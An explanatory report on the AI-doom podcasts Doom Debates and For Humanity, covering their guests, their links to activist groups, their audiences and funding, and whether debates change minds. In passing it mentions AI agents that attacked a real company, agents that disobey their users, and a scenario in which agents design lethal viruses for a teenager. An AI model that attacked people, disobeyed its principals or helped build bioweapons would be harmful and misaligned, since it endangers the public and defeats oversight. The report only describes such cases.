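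People speak loosely in interviews, so a podcast that replies to an offhand remark may not address the speaker's best argument. When Shapira and Stewart discussed Amodei's essay in February, they were at least answering something he had written and revised.

Some people do take such criticism well, as Keith Duggar did when he came on to defend himself. The fundraising page quotes someone, apparently the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called Shapira's point-by-point response to his interview "great" and recommended it. Shapira chose that quotation, so we can't infer from it how his other targets felt. Altman probably won't be more willing to accept the next invitation after an episode with "gaslighting" in its title.

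### Where are the women?

Only one of the 28 guests on Doom Debates is a woman by the show's description: Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Nine of the 35 guests on For Humanity are women, judging by their names and descriptions.

One of the video makers raised the subject with Shapira in February, after he told them his audience was 96% male. He said he didn't know that he was doing anything specific to change this, but expected the balance to shift as the show grew more popular and attracted famous guests, such as Yann LeCun. He agreed that the suggestion to invite more women was "pretty valid", but said that the few available women also got more requests. Lauren, who reviews books online, told him that female guests would help. She hadn't recognised any women among the past guests he listed, although they included Liv Boeree, a poker champion who has also been on Sherman's show.

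Shapira asked the group to put him in touch with women who might like to debate. Earlier in the talk, he had told another video maker that people online love to "rile up women", which may be one reason some women would turn down a confrontational show.

Sherman finds more women largely because he looks beyond AI research. His nine include mothers, a teacher and several campaigners, but no AI researchers. All 17 AI researchers, engineers and founders in the two samples are men. This gives Shapira's explanation some support, since he draws on a mostly male field, but the field does include women who would be suitable opponents. Melanie Mitchell had already argued against Tegmark and Bengio in the Toronto debate that Sherman re-edited in 2023, and Belrose was on Shapira's own list of the best opponents.

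## How close are the shows to groups that want AI development paused?

John Sherman and Liron Shapira have both been campaigners as well as interviewing them. Before he had a show, Shapira joined PauseAI and led chants at its protests through a megaphone. Sherman calls himself a co-founder of Dads Against AGI in his profile on the funding site Manifund. So neither show started out neutral. It matters more whether any of these groups can affect what the hosts say.

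### PauseAI and the group that split from it

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after the open letter that inspired its name. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, is now PauseAI's largest funder. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Both groups hold protests and lobby politicians, and PauseAI rejects breaking the law.

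Shapira kept up his connection with PauseAI once he had an audience. In the notes to a December 2024 episode, he called it "the volunteer organization I'm part of" and invited listeners to say hello in the Doom Debates channel on PauseAI's chat server. A year later, in the notes to a call-in show, he asked people to support both PauseAI and PauseAI US. He didn't mention there that he was a member. Regular viewers would have known this, but newcomers might not have.

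The organisation benefits more than the show does. It can gain donors and volunteers from Shapira's audience, while he gets guests and presumably a few viewers. Elmore appeared on his livestream of 16 September 2025, and that November he released their conversation separately as "These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them work on AI safety. Elmore complained that insiders in AI safety care more about their reputation in technology circles than about reducing the risk.

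Sherman's link to PauseAI is more recent. In January 2026 he interviewed Maxime Fournes, the new head of PauseAI's global organisation, about burnout among campaigners and why small protests are still worth holding. He then went to Brussels with the author Louis Berman for PauseCon, a gathering that trains PauseAI's volunteers, and made an episode there. The AI Risk Network's *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026) calls Berman a "board member" without naming the board. This is probably the board of Sherman's own non-profit, since Berman was travelling with Sherman and his film-maker, but it could be PauseAI's.

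Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that people don't associate it with extreme views. It has no such control over podcasters, and Sherman also gave airtime to Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to break the law as civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore said. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, whose members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and were arrested.

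Sherman interviewed Kirchner that October in an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI". In December Sherman released *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 90-minute documentary made with Stop AI, in which he also interviews Elmore. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, puts the documentary's views at about 60,000.

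Neither is available on the show's channels any more. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in November 2025, saying he had assaulted a member and renounced non-violence. He then disappeared. Sherman publicly begged him not to hurt anyone, warning that violence "would fail miserably", and deleted the interview. Deleting it hid how close Sherman had been to the group, though his wish to stop promoting it is understandable. People can check what was said only because Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both shows, had kept copies.

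### ControlAI, MIRI and the Frame Fellowship

ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, has found that it reaches far more people by paying other creators than through its own YouTube channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million.

ControlAI is linked to Doom Debates through Ori Nagel, the show's producer. Nagel worked on ControlAI's communications for a year and joined Shapira in about August 2025. On the fundraising page, Shapira credits him with increasing ControlAI's social media following tenfold. Nagel's background could affect the show's content, because he now finds guests, prepares episode outlines and edits the recordings. He is also more pessimistic than Shapira, with a P(doom) of about 75%.

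But neither of them got these ideas from ControlAI. Nagel says he first heard Shapira talk about the danger of powerful AI almost twenty years ago. He was already inclined to take the danger seriously when ChatGPT came out, and he went to work in AI safety soon afterwards. If anything, Shapira persuaded Nagel, a publicist who then spent a year at ControlAI. Shapira also says that all of the show's money has come from viewers and YouTube adverts, so ControlAI doesn't seem to be paying him as it pays some other video makers.

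MIRI has influenced the show more than any other group, through Yudkowsky, though Shapira has not said that he ever worked there. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the livestream on which Elmore appeared was an unofficial launch party for the book. That December, Shapira linked to MIRI's annual fundraiser. His own fundraising page says the show can "speed up the diffusion of ideas from research organizations like MIRI" to the general public.

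That is unusually frank for the host of a debate show. Viewers who read it know that Shapira wants one side's ideas to spread. But he also presents the show as the forum that society lacks, and viewers who come for that may not realise how much of his case comes from a single institute.

The Frame Fellowship is a much smaller connection. It brings video makers to San Francisco and gives them mentors, production help and money to make content about AI safety. Shapira gave the fellows one talk by video on 2 February 2026, took questions, and later released the recording as an episode. He encouraged his viewers to apply ("Tell them Liron sent you") and told the fellows that he was hiring interns at $25 an hour.

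His parting advice was to "be explicit that P(Doom) is insanely high". He wanted them to move the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming absurd. At the start of the session, however, the fellows had given their own figures, most of them between 10 and 30%. Only one gave a figure above 50%, and his was conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Another had no figure, and Shapira told him to get one that day.

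Most of them could follow this advice honestly, since a 20% chance of human extinction is insanely high by any ordinary standard. But viewers may take "insanely high" to mean close to certain, so a fellow who thinks the risk is 15% would do better to give that number.

### Sherman's job at the Center for AI Safety

John Sherman's closest tie to an established organisation came in May 2025, when the Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement. Leading scientists had already signed the Center's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and the Center announced that Sherman would take the subject to the wider public and make it a "kitchen-table conversation".

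His job was to build a team, launch a network of podcasts, commission emotional video adverts, and work with influencers and local groups. He would also be the Center's national spokesperson on television, radio and other people's podcasts. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said the public deserved to know what was going on with superintelligence and "have a say in the matter".

The appointment seems to have lasted only weeks. Shapira announced on X that the Center had fired Sherman over an earlier remark. According to Shapira, Sherman had said that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how dangerous the technology was. Shapira is a friend and colleague of Sherman's, so this account isn't impartial. The Center posted its own brief statement. One reader sympathetic to Sherman thought it could mean either that the Center was giving in to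 public pressure, or that it hadn't known about such comments and considered them grounds for dismissal.

The second possibility would be a little embarrassing for the Center, because Sherman had by then made about a year and a half of public episodes. The Center knew he was blunt, since its own press release quoted him on families being "slaughtered". The remark about laboratories was different because a spokesperson was raising the idea of people attacking a workplace, even if he only meant to predict that they would.

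People who worry about AI risk disagreed about the decision. Some thought the Center had let hostile critics choose its staff, and that dropping him made the critics look right. Others worried that colleagues trying to get a law passed would have to answer for everything he had ever said on air. One suggested that people need to say such things, but perhaps at another organisation.

In July Sherman started The AI Risk Network, whose planned shows closely matched those in the Center's announcement. He seems to have continued with the plan without the Center as his employer.

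The Center still wanted somebody to speak to the public, and in June 2026 it made Rochelle Nadhiri its head of public engagement. Its announcement describes her as a communications strategist with two decades of experience, including as an executive at Robinhood and Meta (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Her job is to turn safety research into stories for people outside the field. This is close to what Sherman was going to do, but she is not a campaigning podcaster.

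The dismissal doesn't appear to have caused a lasting feud. Shapira was still inviting the Center's researchers onto Doom Debates in the late summer of 2026.

### What do the hosts want listeners to do?

Shapira calls his show the "top of the funnel", meaning that people learn about the danger there and then look for ways to act on it. When a Frame fellow asked what people should do, he mentioned writing to a member of Congress, joining a protest, talking to friends and treating AI as a voting issue, without putting any of these first. He thinks policy can make the most difference, and he seemed to agree with PauseAI that at this late stage only a treaty would be enough. But he mainly asks people to share the show.

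As a result, viewers whom Shapira convinces have to work out for themselves how watching a debate leads to a treaty between the United States and China. The links to PauseAI partly help, since a volunteer organisation can at least tell newcomers when the next meeting is.

Sherman promises listeners more, and his standing description of For Humanity on an AI Risk Network page says they will learn "what you can do to help save humanity". In 2024 he held weekly video meetings, and in Brussels he joined an event meant to make activists more effective, where he was in a gloomy mood. The network's notes to the episode say that nothing is working fast enough and that almost nobody turns up despite "80% public support". The notes don't specify what 80% of the public supports. If the figure comes from a survey that asked whether people want AI to be safe, it is very weak evidence of how many would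 attend a protest.

Sherman's ideas about what would work have also changed. In January 2026 he interviewed Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation and who thinks AI companies are using the same methods. Sparber argued that a rich industry can delay or weaken almost any law, so campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business through lawsuits, investor worries and local opposition to data centres. By March, Sherman was arguing that laws and treaties alone won't save us.

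The two hosts, who present a weekly news show together, give their audiences different advice. Shapira wants enough public attention to get a treaty, while Sherman wants to hurt the companies financially as well. Sherman's approach gives people more to do where they live, because a resident can oppose a local data centre but can't negotiate with China. But a company facing high costs in one country may move its work to another, which a treaty is meant to prevent.

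In practice, their requests are more alike than their theories. The network's notes to eight episodes from November 2025 to March 2026 all end by asking people to subscribe, which may help explain why so few people turn up.

### Do they ever disagree with their allies?

Sherman's main event in Brussels was a live debate with Max Winga of ControlAI over whether campaigners should talk about extinction directly or begin with harms people can already see. The disagreement was real, and they aired it in front of the movement's own volunteers, where it could be awkward. Sherman's doubts about treaties also put him at odds with PauseAI, whose main demand is a treaty.

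Shapira disagrees with allies more often. He is much less sure of doom than MIRI's leaders are. In November 2025 he debated Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who thinks AGI could be decades away. A week later he released a debate between Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, and Jeremy Gillen, a former one, about whether engineers should focus on making AI "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms thought this was the most plausible way to build superintelligence and survive, but Gillen was sceptical.

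He has also criticised the rationalist community, though he learned the argument for doom there. In an episode with Elmore, he discussed its failure to rally behind a cause and used the phrase "circular firing squad". That December, he still asked his viewers to donate to LessWrong, the community's main website.

These examples are good evidence that no group gives either host a script. The Center for AI Safety is the only group known to have employed a host while he was making his show, and the only one known to have punished a host for something he said. PauseAI and MIRI have much less power over Shapira because he doesn't rely on them for his living.

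A host can still be gentler with friends or with people whose organisations might fund him. Shapira moderated a debate between Dean Ball and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and released it in November 2025. About ten weeks later, he told the Frame fellows that he had applied to the institute's media programme and had thought his odds were good, partly because he knew Tegmark personally. The institute had not given him a grant. This doesn't show that he favoured Tegmark, but if he had applied before the debate, viewers should have known.

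The disagreements are also fairly narrow, covering when superintelligence will arrive, how likely it is to kill us and which tactics might prevent it. Shapira pressed Robin Hanson for two hours on why he wasn't worried, but his published conversation with Elmore lasts 16 minutes. Its chapters cover her work, the resistance she has met from other people in AI safety, and the allies she has lost. Judging by their titles, none covers whether a pause could be enforced or what people would lose if it lasted for decades.

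## How many people watch, and who pays?

When the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman in May 2025, it credited For Humanity with over 150,000 YouTube subscribers. The transcript of a talk Shapira gave to the Frame fellows nine months later has the same number for Doom Debates. The number fits other figures for For Humanity, but it may be ten times too high for Doom Debates.

For Humanity was growing quickly. In a fundraising appeal from about spring 2025, Dads Against AGI, which Sherman founded with Louis Berman, put the channel's subscribers at over 100,000 in one paragraph and more than 50,000 in another, presumably because somebody updated only the first figure. By July the channel had about 200,000.

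Doom Debates started much smaller. In August 2024, Shapira wrote in the comments on its Manifund page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, that it had 640 subscribers and that he was aiming for 10,000 by the end of the year. In the February talk, he said that a show could live on advertising with an audience 25 or 50 times bigger than his, and then that a YouTuber might manage with 500,000. If he meant subscribers both times, he had between 10,000 and 20,000. He may well have said "15K", which a transcriber could easily turn into "150K".

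| Date | Show | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Doom Debates | 640 subscribers, about 1,400 views per episode |
| Spring 2025 | For Humanity | Over 50,000 or over 100,000 subscribers |
| May 2025 | For Humanity | Over 150,000 subscribers |
| July 2025 | For Humanity | About 200,000 subscribers |
| Late 2025 | Doom Debates | 40,000 views a month |
| February 2026 | Doom Debates | About 2,000 watch hours per video |
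| August 2026 | Doom Debates | Over 20,000 watch hours and 10,000 podcast downloads a month |

Shapira also told the fellows that 80% of his audience was in the United States, Britain and Canada, and that 96% was male.

### Why do the figures disagree?

Subscriber counts include people who have lost interest, since they often don't unsubscribe. Someone who leaves after two minutes adds as much to the view count as someone who watches to the end. Watch hours are a better measure of attention because they total the time all viewers spend, but they don't show how many people watched.

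Doom Debates had 25,600 views in its first two months. The average viewer watched for 13 and a half minutes, about 15% of an episode, for a total of about 5,800 watch hours. If viewers still watch 15%, an episode of the show's median length needs about 10,000 views to reach 2,000 watch hours. It would need fewer than 1,600 if everyone watched the whole episode.

A channel can also gain many subscribers from little viewing. In the appeal, Sherman describes making very short videos that begin with a life tip or a surprising fact and end with a brief warning about AI. He wrote that some of them turned 20 to 30% of their viewers into subscribers. Suppose 100,000 people watch a 30-second video like this to the end and a quarter of them subscribe. The channel gains 25,000 subscribers from about 830 hours of viewing, less than half the viewing time that one episode of Doom Debates gets. These subscribers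 came for something else, though some may go on to watch an hour-long interview about extinction.

Advertising can add many views but little watch time. Dads Against AGI promised to spend every dollar from its appeal on Google and YouTube adverts for its episodes and short videos. It wanted to "scale our ad testing", so it had apparently already bought some. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025) puts the price of promoting a video on YouTube at about three cents per 15-second view. At that price, $20,000 buys about 670,000 views but only 2,800 watch hours, as many as Doom Debates now gets in about four days.

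Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, commented on that study that some podcasts in the field pay for promotion, though he didn't say which. He suggested comparing likes with views. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he considers 20 to 40 times too low for a video without paid promotion. In August 2024 Doom Debates was averaging 70 likes for 1,400 views, or 5%, so by his test people were finding it without adverts. Shapira now lists YouTube adverts among the things donations help pay for, but doesn't give an amount.

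There is nothing wrong with buying adverts for a cause. But once a channel does it, its view count partly measures its budget.

Podcast downloads are even harder to interpret, because an app may fetch an episode that nobody plays. Chart positions aren't much help either. Doom Debates reached 48th place among technology podcasts on Apple's Canadian chart in December 2024, according to My Podcast Data, but a year later its own podcast feed was still getting only a few hundred listens per episode. Still, if people played half of each of the 10,000 monthly downloads, that would add more than 6,000 hours to the 20,000 on YouTube.

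### Who pays for Doom Debates?

For the first year, Shapira worked unpaid and covered the costs himself, living on his savings and income from his relationship-coaching company. Then a viewer gave him one Bitcoin. He hired Ori Nagel as a full-time producer, had a studio built, and began asking the rest of his audience for money.

By August 2026 viewers had given Doom Debates over $200,000, including $150,000 from one person, whose total had reached $200,000 by 3 September. Three others had given $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000, another 22 had given between $1,000 and $5,000 each, and 52 had given between $10 and $500 each. Doom Debates puts the total at over $250,000, but the gifts on its list add up to at least $267,000 and perhaps as much as $381,000. The largest donor has therefore given between half and three-quarters of the money.

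Doom Debates costs $150,000 a year to make. Nagel's salary is $120,000 of that, and the rest goes on interns and other outside help. Shapira takes no pay and has promised not to take any before 2028.

Advertising on Doom Debates brought in about $400 a month in February 2026, and paid subscriptions to the show's newsletter bring in about the same. Together they cover about 7% of the costs. Shapira estimated that he would need 25 times as many views to pay for production from adverts alone. He estimated that this would put him level with the Dwarkesh Podcast, a well-known interview show about technology.

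He tells viewers that $10 a month won't make much difference. Anyone who gives $1,000 or more becomes a "Mission Partner" and can join a private chat channel, where donors see episodes early and can help shape the show. He told the fellows he was looking for wealthy people who cared a lot about the cause, such as early buyers of cryptocurrency, and he found a few. In early September 2026 the show had about $50,000 in the bank, enough for four months, and no money yet for 2027.

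### Who pays for For Humanity?

Sherman had much less money, at least at first. In the appeal, he said he had raised about $30,000 over the previous twelve months, mostly from listeners and subscribers. He wanted a million subscribers within nine months. Asked what would happen if the project failed, he wrote, "I will not fail. I do not fail. I cannot fail," which doesn't help a donor judge the risk.

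The appeal raised $20,181, according to John Sherman's account page on Manifund. Manifund's record of Berman's donations confirms that he gave $20,000 of it, and everyone else on the site gave a total of $181. Berman is a currency trader who has written two books about AI risk and lobbies as a volunteer for PauseAI US. He co-founded the organisation the appeal was for, so his gift is more like an owner putting money into his own business than a sign of public support.

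These figures are from before Sherman worked briefly at the Center for AI Safety and started The AI Risk Network, so they are a poor guide to what his five shows cost now.

### What can a few donors do to a show?

There is no sign that any donor has told Shapira what to say. He also has more freedom than most people who rely on donations, because he doesn't live on the money. He has told donors that if it ran out, he would carry on alone with fewer, less polished episodes. Nagel, who finds the guests and edits the recordings, depends more on donations and could lose his job if one viewer decided not to give again.

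A slower effect seems more likely. Most people who give thousands of dollars to a show about extinction already think extinction is a serious possibility, and they are giving to a campaign to "lower P(Doom)". If a guest convinced Shapira that the risk was only 2%, some viewers would stay for the arguments, but his largest donors probably wouldn't keep paying $150,000 a year for them. Even if he is honest, the prospect of losing those donors could make it slightly easier for him to notice the flaws in one side's arguments.

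Shapira would need a far bigger audience to live on advertising, and he might be tempted to attract it by being more alarming. Grants can influence a show more directly. He advised the fellows to ask any fund that turned them down what they should change: "Just tell me what's worth a grant to you." That's sensible fundraising, but a host who acts on the answer lets the fund choose part of the programme. Shapira was about to apply to another fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

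### What does a dollar buy?

Chen works at Manifund, which handles donations for both shows, and Abramovitch gives away money through it. In his introduction to their study, Chen said that videos on AI safety were among Manifund's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieved. The two of them estimated how much attention various channels got for each dollar, using this formula:

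quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The last three terms are weights:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more money or influence counts as more.
- Qf is fidelity, or how well the video gets its message across. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If you would swap five minutes of another video for one of his, that video gets 0.2.
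- Qm is how close the message is to the one you want people to hear, from -1 to 1. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause.

Abramovitch and Chen then divided the result by the cost, including a market wage for creators who worked unpaid. Good channels got about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes did best, and long podcasts and very short clips generally did worse. One long podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, did well, but it has sponsors, and the study subtracted its income from its costs.

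Doom Debates came third from the bottom. Michael Dickens, one of the commenters, recalculated the ranking in three ways without the quality weights, and Doom Debates came last of ten channels each time. By his figures, it got about one view per dollar, while The AI Risk Network got eight. Those figures and the study's numbers for Miles imply roughly 130 minutes of viewing per dollar for the network and about 20 for Doom Debates.

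These numbers are rough, so a difference of a few places in the ranking means little. When creators didn't send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33% of each video. Trazzi objected that his own most popular podcasts averaged 12%, and Shapira reported a similar figure, 15%, in 2024. For a long podcast, the assumption could therefore produce an estimate more than double the real viewing time. Trazzi also said that the study had put one of his channels at 18 minutes per dollar when the right figure was 160. Miles calculated that it had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least twelve, partly because it left out the videos he had made for another channel.

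Shapira's figures from 2026 are more reliable, because YouTube measures watch hours directly. The show gets 20,000 hours a month, or 14.4 million minutes a year, and costs $150,000 a year, which works out to 96 viewer-minutes per dollar. Counting the host's unpaid time at $100,000 a year, the rate the study used for another creator, lowers this to about 58. That is still about three times the show's apparent figure from a year earlier, and far more than the eight minutes that a dollar spent on YouTube adverts would buy.

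The study's 150 to 300 includes the quality weights and the 96 doesn't, so comparing them doesn't show that Doom Debates is poor value. Abramovitch gave the show 0.4 for fidelity. If a donor counts its average viewer as six ordinary people and gives the message 0.8, the three weights multiply to 1.92, and 58 minutes become 111. With 2 for the audience and 0.5 for the message, the product is 0.4, and 58 minutes become 23. An accelerationist would give the message a negative weight, so every extra viewer would make the result worse. A fairer comparison for the 96 is the roughly 120 viewer-minutes per dollar that Mox, a San Francisco workspace, claimed when advertising a fellowship for video makers, apparently without any weights.

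Dickens's more basic objection was that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters much less than the first. If so, the formula overstates the value of a show with episodes of over an hour. Abramovitch replied that nobody changes their life because of a one-minute video, but people do sometimes act on a long podcast or a book.

That reply suggests he really cares about action, as Trazzi (2025) pointed out in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. Trazzi's best example is Siliconversations, a small channel that wasn't in the study. In May 2025 it released a video entirely about how to email your representative about AI, using a tool made by ControlAI. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with a much larger channel on a video that got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood that it had produced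 far fewer emails. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

Doom Debates would probably do badly by that measure, since Shapira seldom asks for anything more specific than sharing the show. Trazzi accepts that his measure is short-sighted, because a video might be the first step towards a career change years later. The measure also depends on what the action is worth, and an email to a politician is very easy to send.

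### Is the audience growing fast enough?

Shapira replied that the study was unfair to young projects, and that its method would have ranked the chip company Nvidia low in its first year. Doom Debates came last in all of Dickens's rankings, but he thought they underrated it because most of its value comes from the chance that it will one day be very big. Abramovitch had left out future growth because many creators wanted him to count theirs and he thought this would introduce too much bias. He seems right to keep it out of a ranking, but a donor still has to guess how much a project will grow.

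Doom Debates got about 2,900 watch hours a month in the summer of 2024 and over 20,000 two years later, a sevenfold increase. Another three years at that pace would multiply watch hours by about 18. Shapira tells donors that the show could grow by 10 to 100 times within one to three years. The bottom of that range looks possible, but the top looks very unlikely. Unlike Sherman, Shapira also said in 2024 what would count as failure. He would conclude that the project had not gone as he hoped if viewership grew by less than 50% in a year before the show had 250,000 subscribers.

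He expected interest in extinction to rise quickly, and it did within weeks of his August appeal. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off the burst of activity in Congress that made Sherman more hopeful, and warnings of extinction from people inside AI companies filled the news. If a lack of public attention has limited these shows' audiences, those audiences should have grown sharply that autumn.

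In early December, Shapira's page on Manifund still had the summer's figures of 20,000 watch hours and 10,000 downloads. In the comments below them, he thanked more than a dozen people around August, when he was asking for money, but only about four between October and early December. That doesn't look like a rush of new supporters, though by then he had already raised enough for the year, and new viewers don't usually send money straight away.

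## Do debates and frightening messages change minds?

A bigger audience helps John Sherman and Liron Shapira only if watching changes what people believe or do. In mid-2025, Shapira told the podcaster Eneasz Brodski that a debate usually doesn't change a guest's P(doom) at all, and called one rise of five percentage points his "greatest victory". He didn't name the guest, but he almost certainly meant Liam Robins, a mathematics student whose P(doom) went from 3% to 8% on the show that July.

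Most of their conversation had no effect on that figure. Robins had multiplied his 38% from the Doom Train by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 to allow for failed prophecies, unworried forecasters and calm insiders, which left him with 9% of his original number. Shapira challenged the last discount by reading out praise for Yudkowsky and Soares's book from two former American security officials. Robins then softened the discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which left him with 22% of the 38%, or about 8%. He didn't change his probability for any stop on the train, so he seems to have moved because he learned who else was worried rather than because he found a flaw in his reasoning about AI.

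Shapira also made the change sound bigger than it was. He compared it to going from 50% to more than 90%, then settled on "maybe more than 80%". Robins's odds of doom had gone up a little less than threefold, which would take someone from 50% to about 74%. Robins said his gut feeling was still about 5%, and he agreed when Shapira suggested that he almost saw the whole thing as a theoretical exercise.

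Just over a year later, Robins raised his estimate to 17%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he called his old discounts "completely wrong", dropped two of them and replaced the third with a weighted average. He gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own figure from the train, which had risen to 42%. If that figure had stayed at its 2025 level, the new method would still have given him 15.5%, so nearly all of the increase came from the change in method.

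Shapira had complained on air that the discounts looked tacked on, and Robins had defended them. Robins may have changed his mind slowly, as Brodski did about God. Brodski told Shapira that no single conversation had talked him out of his belief and that it had taken months. Robins thanks Shapira for the Doom Train and the invitation, but he gives other reasons for changing his method. He now thinks that most failed prophets were cranks, unlike the scientists worried about AI, and that insiders have since begun to warn people. After a year in which AI agents attacked a real company, he might have changed his mind without appearing on a podcast.

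### Noah Smith's tenfold rise

Steven Bonnell, Michael Levitt and Noah Smith have also moved towards Shapira's view since 2025. Smith's case is the most striking because he writes about economics for more than 400,000 subscribers. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira introduced Smith's return in March 2026 as breaking news. Smith's new figure was 10%, but when Shapira asked ten minutes in what he would have said the year before, Smith answered, "Well, probably about ten percent, I think." Shapira replied that he had thought they were going to announce a big update.

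Smith clarified that he would have said 10% a year earlier if he had known what AI agents would be like, and he agreed that his estimate had risen about tenfold. But his December 2025 figure of 0.1% was for total extinction, while the 10% also includes the collapse of civilisation. He now thought he "maybe" would have put that broader risk at 1% before, so the tenfold rise compares his new estimate with one he supplied afterwards. He expected some people to survive a collapse and wouldn't guess whether they could rebuild.

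Smith had arrived at 10% partly by arguing with chatbots, which started at 1.5% and which he "badgered" until they reached 10%. He had also seen a survey in which estimates clustered around zero and around 10%. He was open about his method, but pushing a chatbot until it raises its number is a poor way to estimate a probability.

Smith's reasons for worrying more are better. He used to expect AI to start disobeying as it grew more powerful, which would warn everyone in time. After watching coding agents carry out long tasks, he concluded that AI could become extremely powerful while still doing whatever it was told. In his main scenario, an angry teenager gets a set of agents to design a hundred lethal viruses and order them from a laboratory. His estimate of the risk is now closer to Shapira's, but he doesn't accept Shapira's argument and still thinks a superintelligence acting for itself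 is very unlikely to kill us.

News of AI agents going rogue even lowers his estimate. He argued that an agent that disobeys its user might also disobey a terrorist, and that a small disaster would make people take precautions. For Humanity's guests see the same kind of news as confirming their fears.

Smith doesn't credit the debate either in his own account, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. Readers had asked why he suddenly sounded so gloomy, and he admitted it was partly because his rabbit had been ill. The other reason was that in 2023 he had thought of language models as things that talk, and had missed that they could also write and run code. Doom Debates publicized his change of mind heavily, but there is little sign that the show caused it.

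### What happens to the audience

Shapira's debates can be useful even if they never change a guest's mind. Listeners can change their minds in private, without a guest's pressure to defend a public position against an opponent who is waiting for a concession.

Brodski thinks the debates between atheists and believers in the 2000s worked this way. He said they were mostly displays of skill and hardly ever persuaded the other debater, but the country became much more accepting of atheism over the following years. Shapira agreed and said the world needs people who keep making the same good arguments. The precedent is encouraging for him, but religious belief was changing for many reasons, and neither man had a way to separate the effect of the debates from the other causes.

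Some debates do poll their audiences. The best-known vote on AI risk took place on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debate, the Toronto event that Sherman later re-edited. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Tegmark and Bengio that AI poses an existential threat, and 33% sided with LeCun and Mitchell. Afterwards, the split was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the sceptics as the winners because they gained three points.

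This result is weak evidence. Karl von Wendt, a writer who sided with Tegmark and Bengio, explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. Nobody outside the organisers knows how many did. Even with replies from a random sample of 500 people, the margin of error would have been about four points. A net change of three points could also result from many people switching in both directions. Because the question was yes or no, someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 2% to 20% might not have changed their vote.

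Still, 92% of the audience had said they were willing to change their minds, and a large shift towards the doomers would probably have shown up. Von Wendt suspected that people new to the subject found familiar replies, such as that people have always feared new technology, easier to accept than an unfamiliar argument about an AI's goals. He admitted that this was speculation and that he was biased.

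Audience opinion can shift a lot during one debate. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes a debate in which support for the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence" rose from 30% to 59%. But 29% of the audience was undecided at the start, and distrusting promises about AI is much easier than accepting that it will kill everyone.

Doom Debates and For Humanity don't appear to have published a poll of this kind. The flags at Shapira's session in June 2026 only determined when the challengers rotated.

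The event closest to a test of the shows' message took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talked for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised objections he had collected beforehand. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. The format was roughly that of a Doom Debates episode, except that the doomer was the guest.

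Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who filled in an anonymous survey before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming nobody interfered with the AI companies. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60%. Counting each range as its midpoint, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a large jump mostly because the ranges were so wide. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

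The people who knew least moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. If the pattern holds more widely, Sherman is talking to the people who are easiest to persuade, while many of Shapira's regular viewers have already moved as far as they will. But the first row covers only 15 people, and the 20% of experts who went down were two people.

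The study has bigger problems, starting with its lack of a comparison group. Without one, it can't separate the effect of the argument from that of sitting in a room full of worried people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and the second survey came straight after the event, when people may have felt some pressure to report that it had persuaded them.

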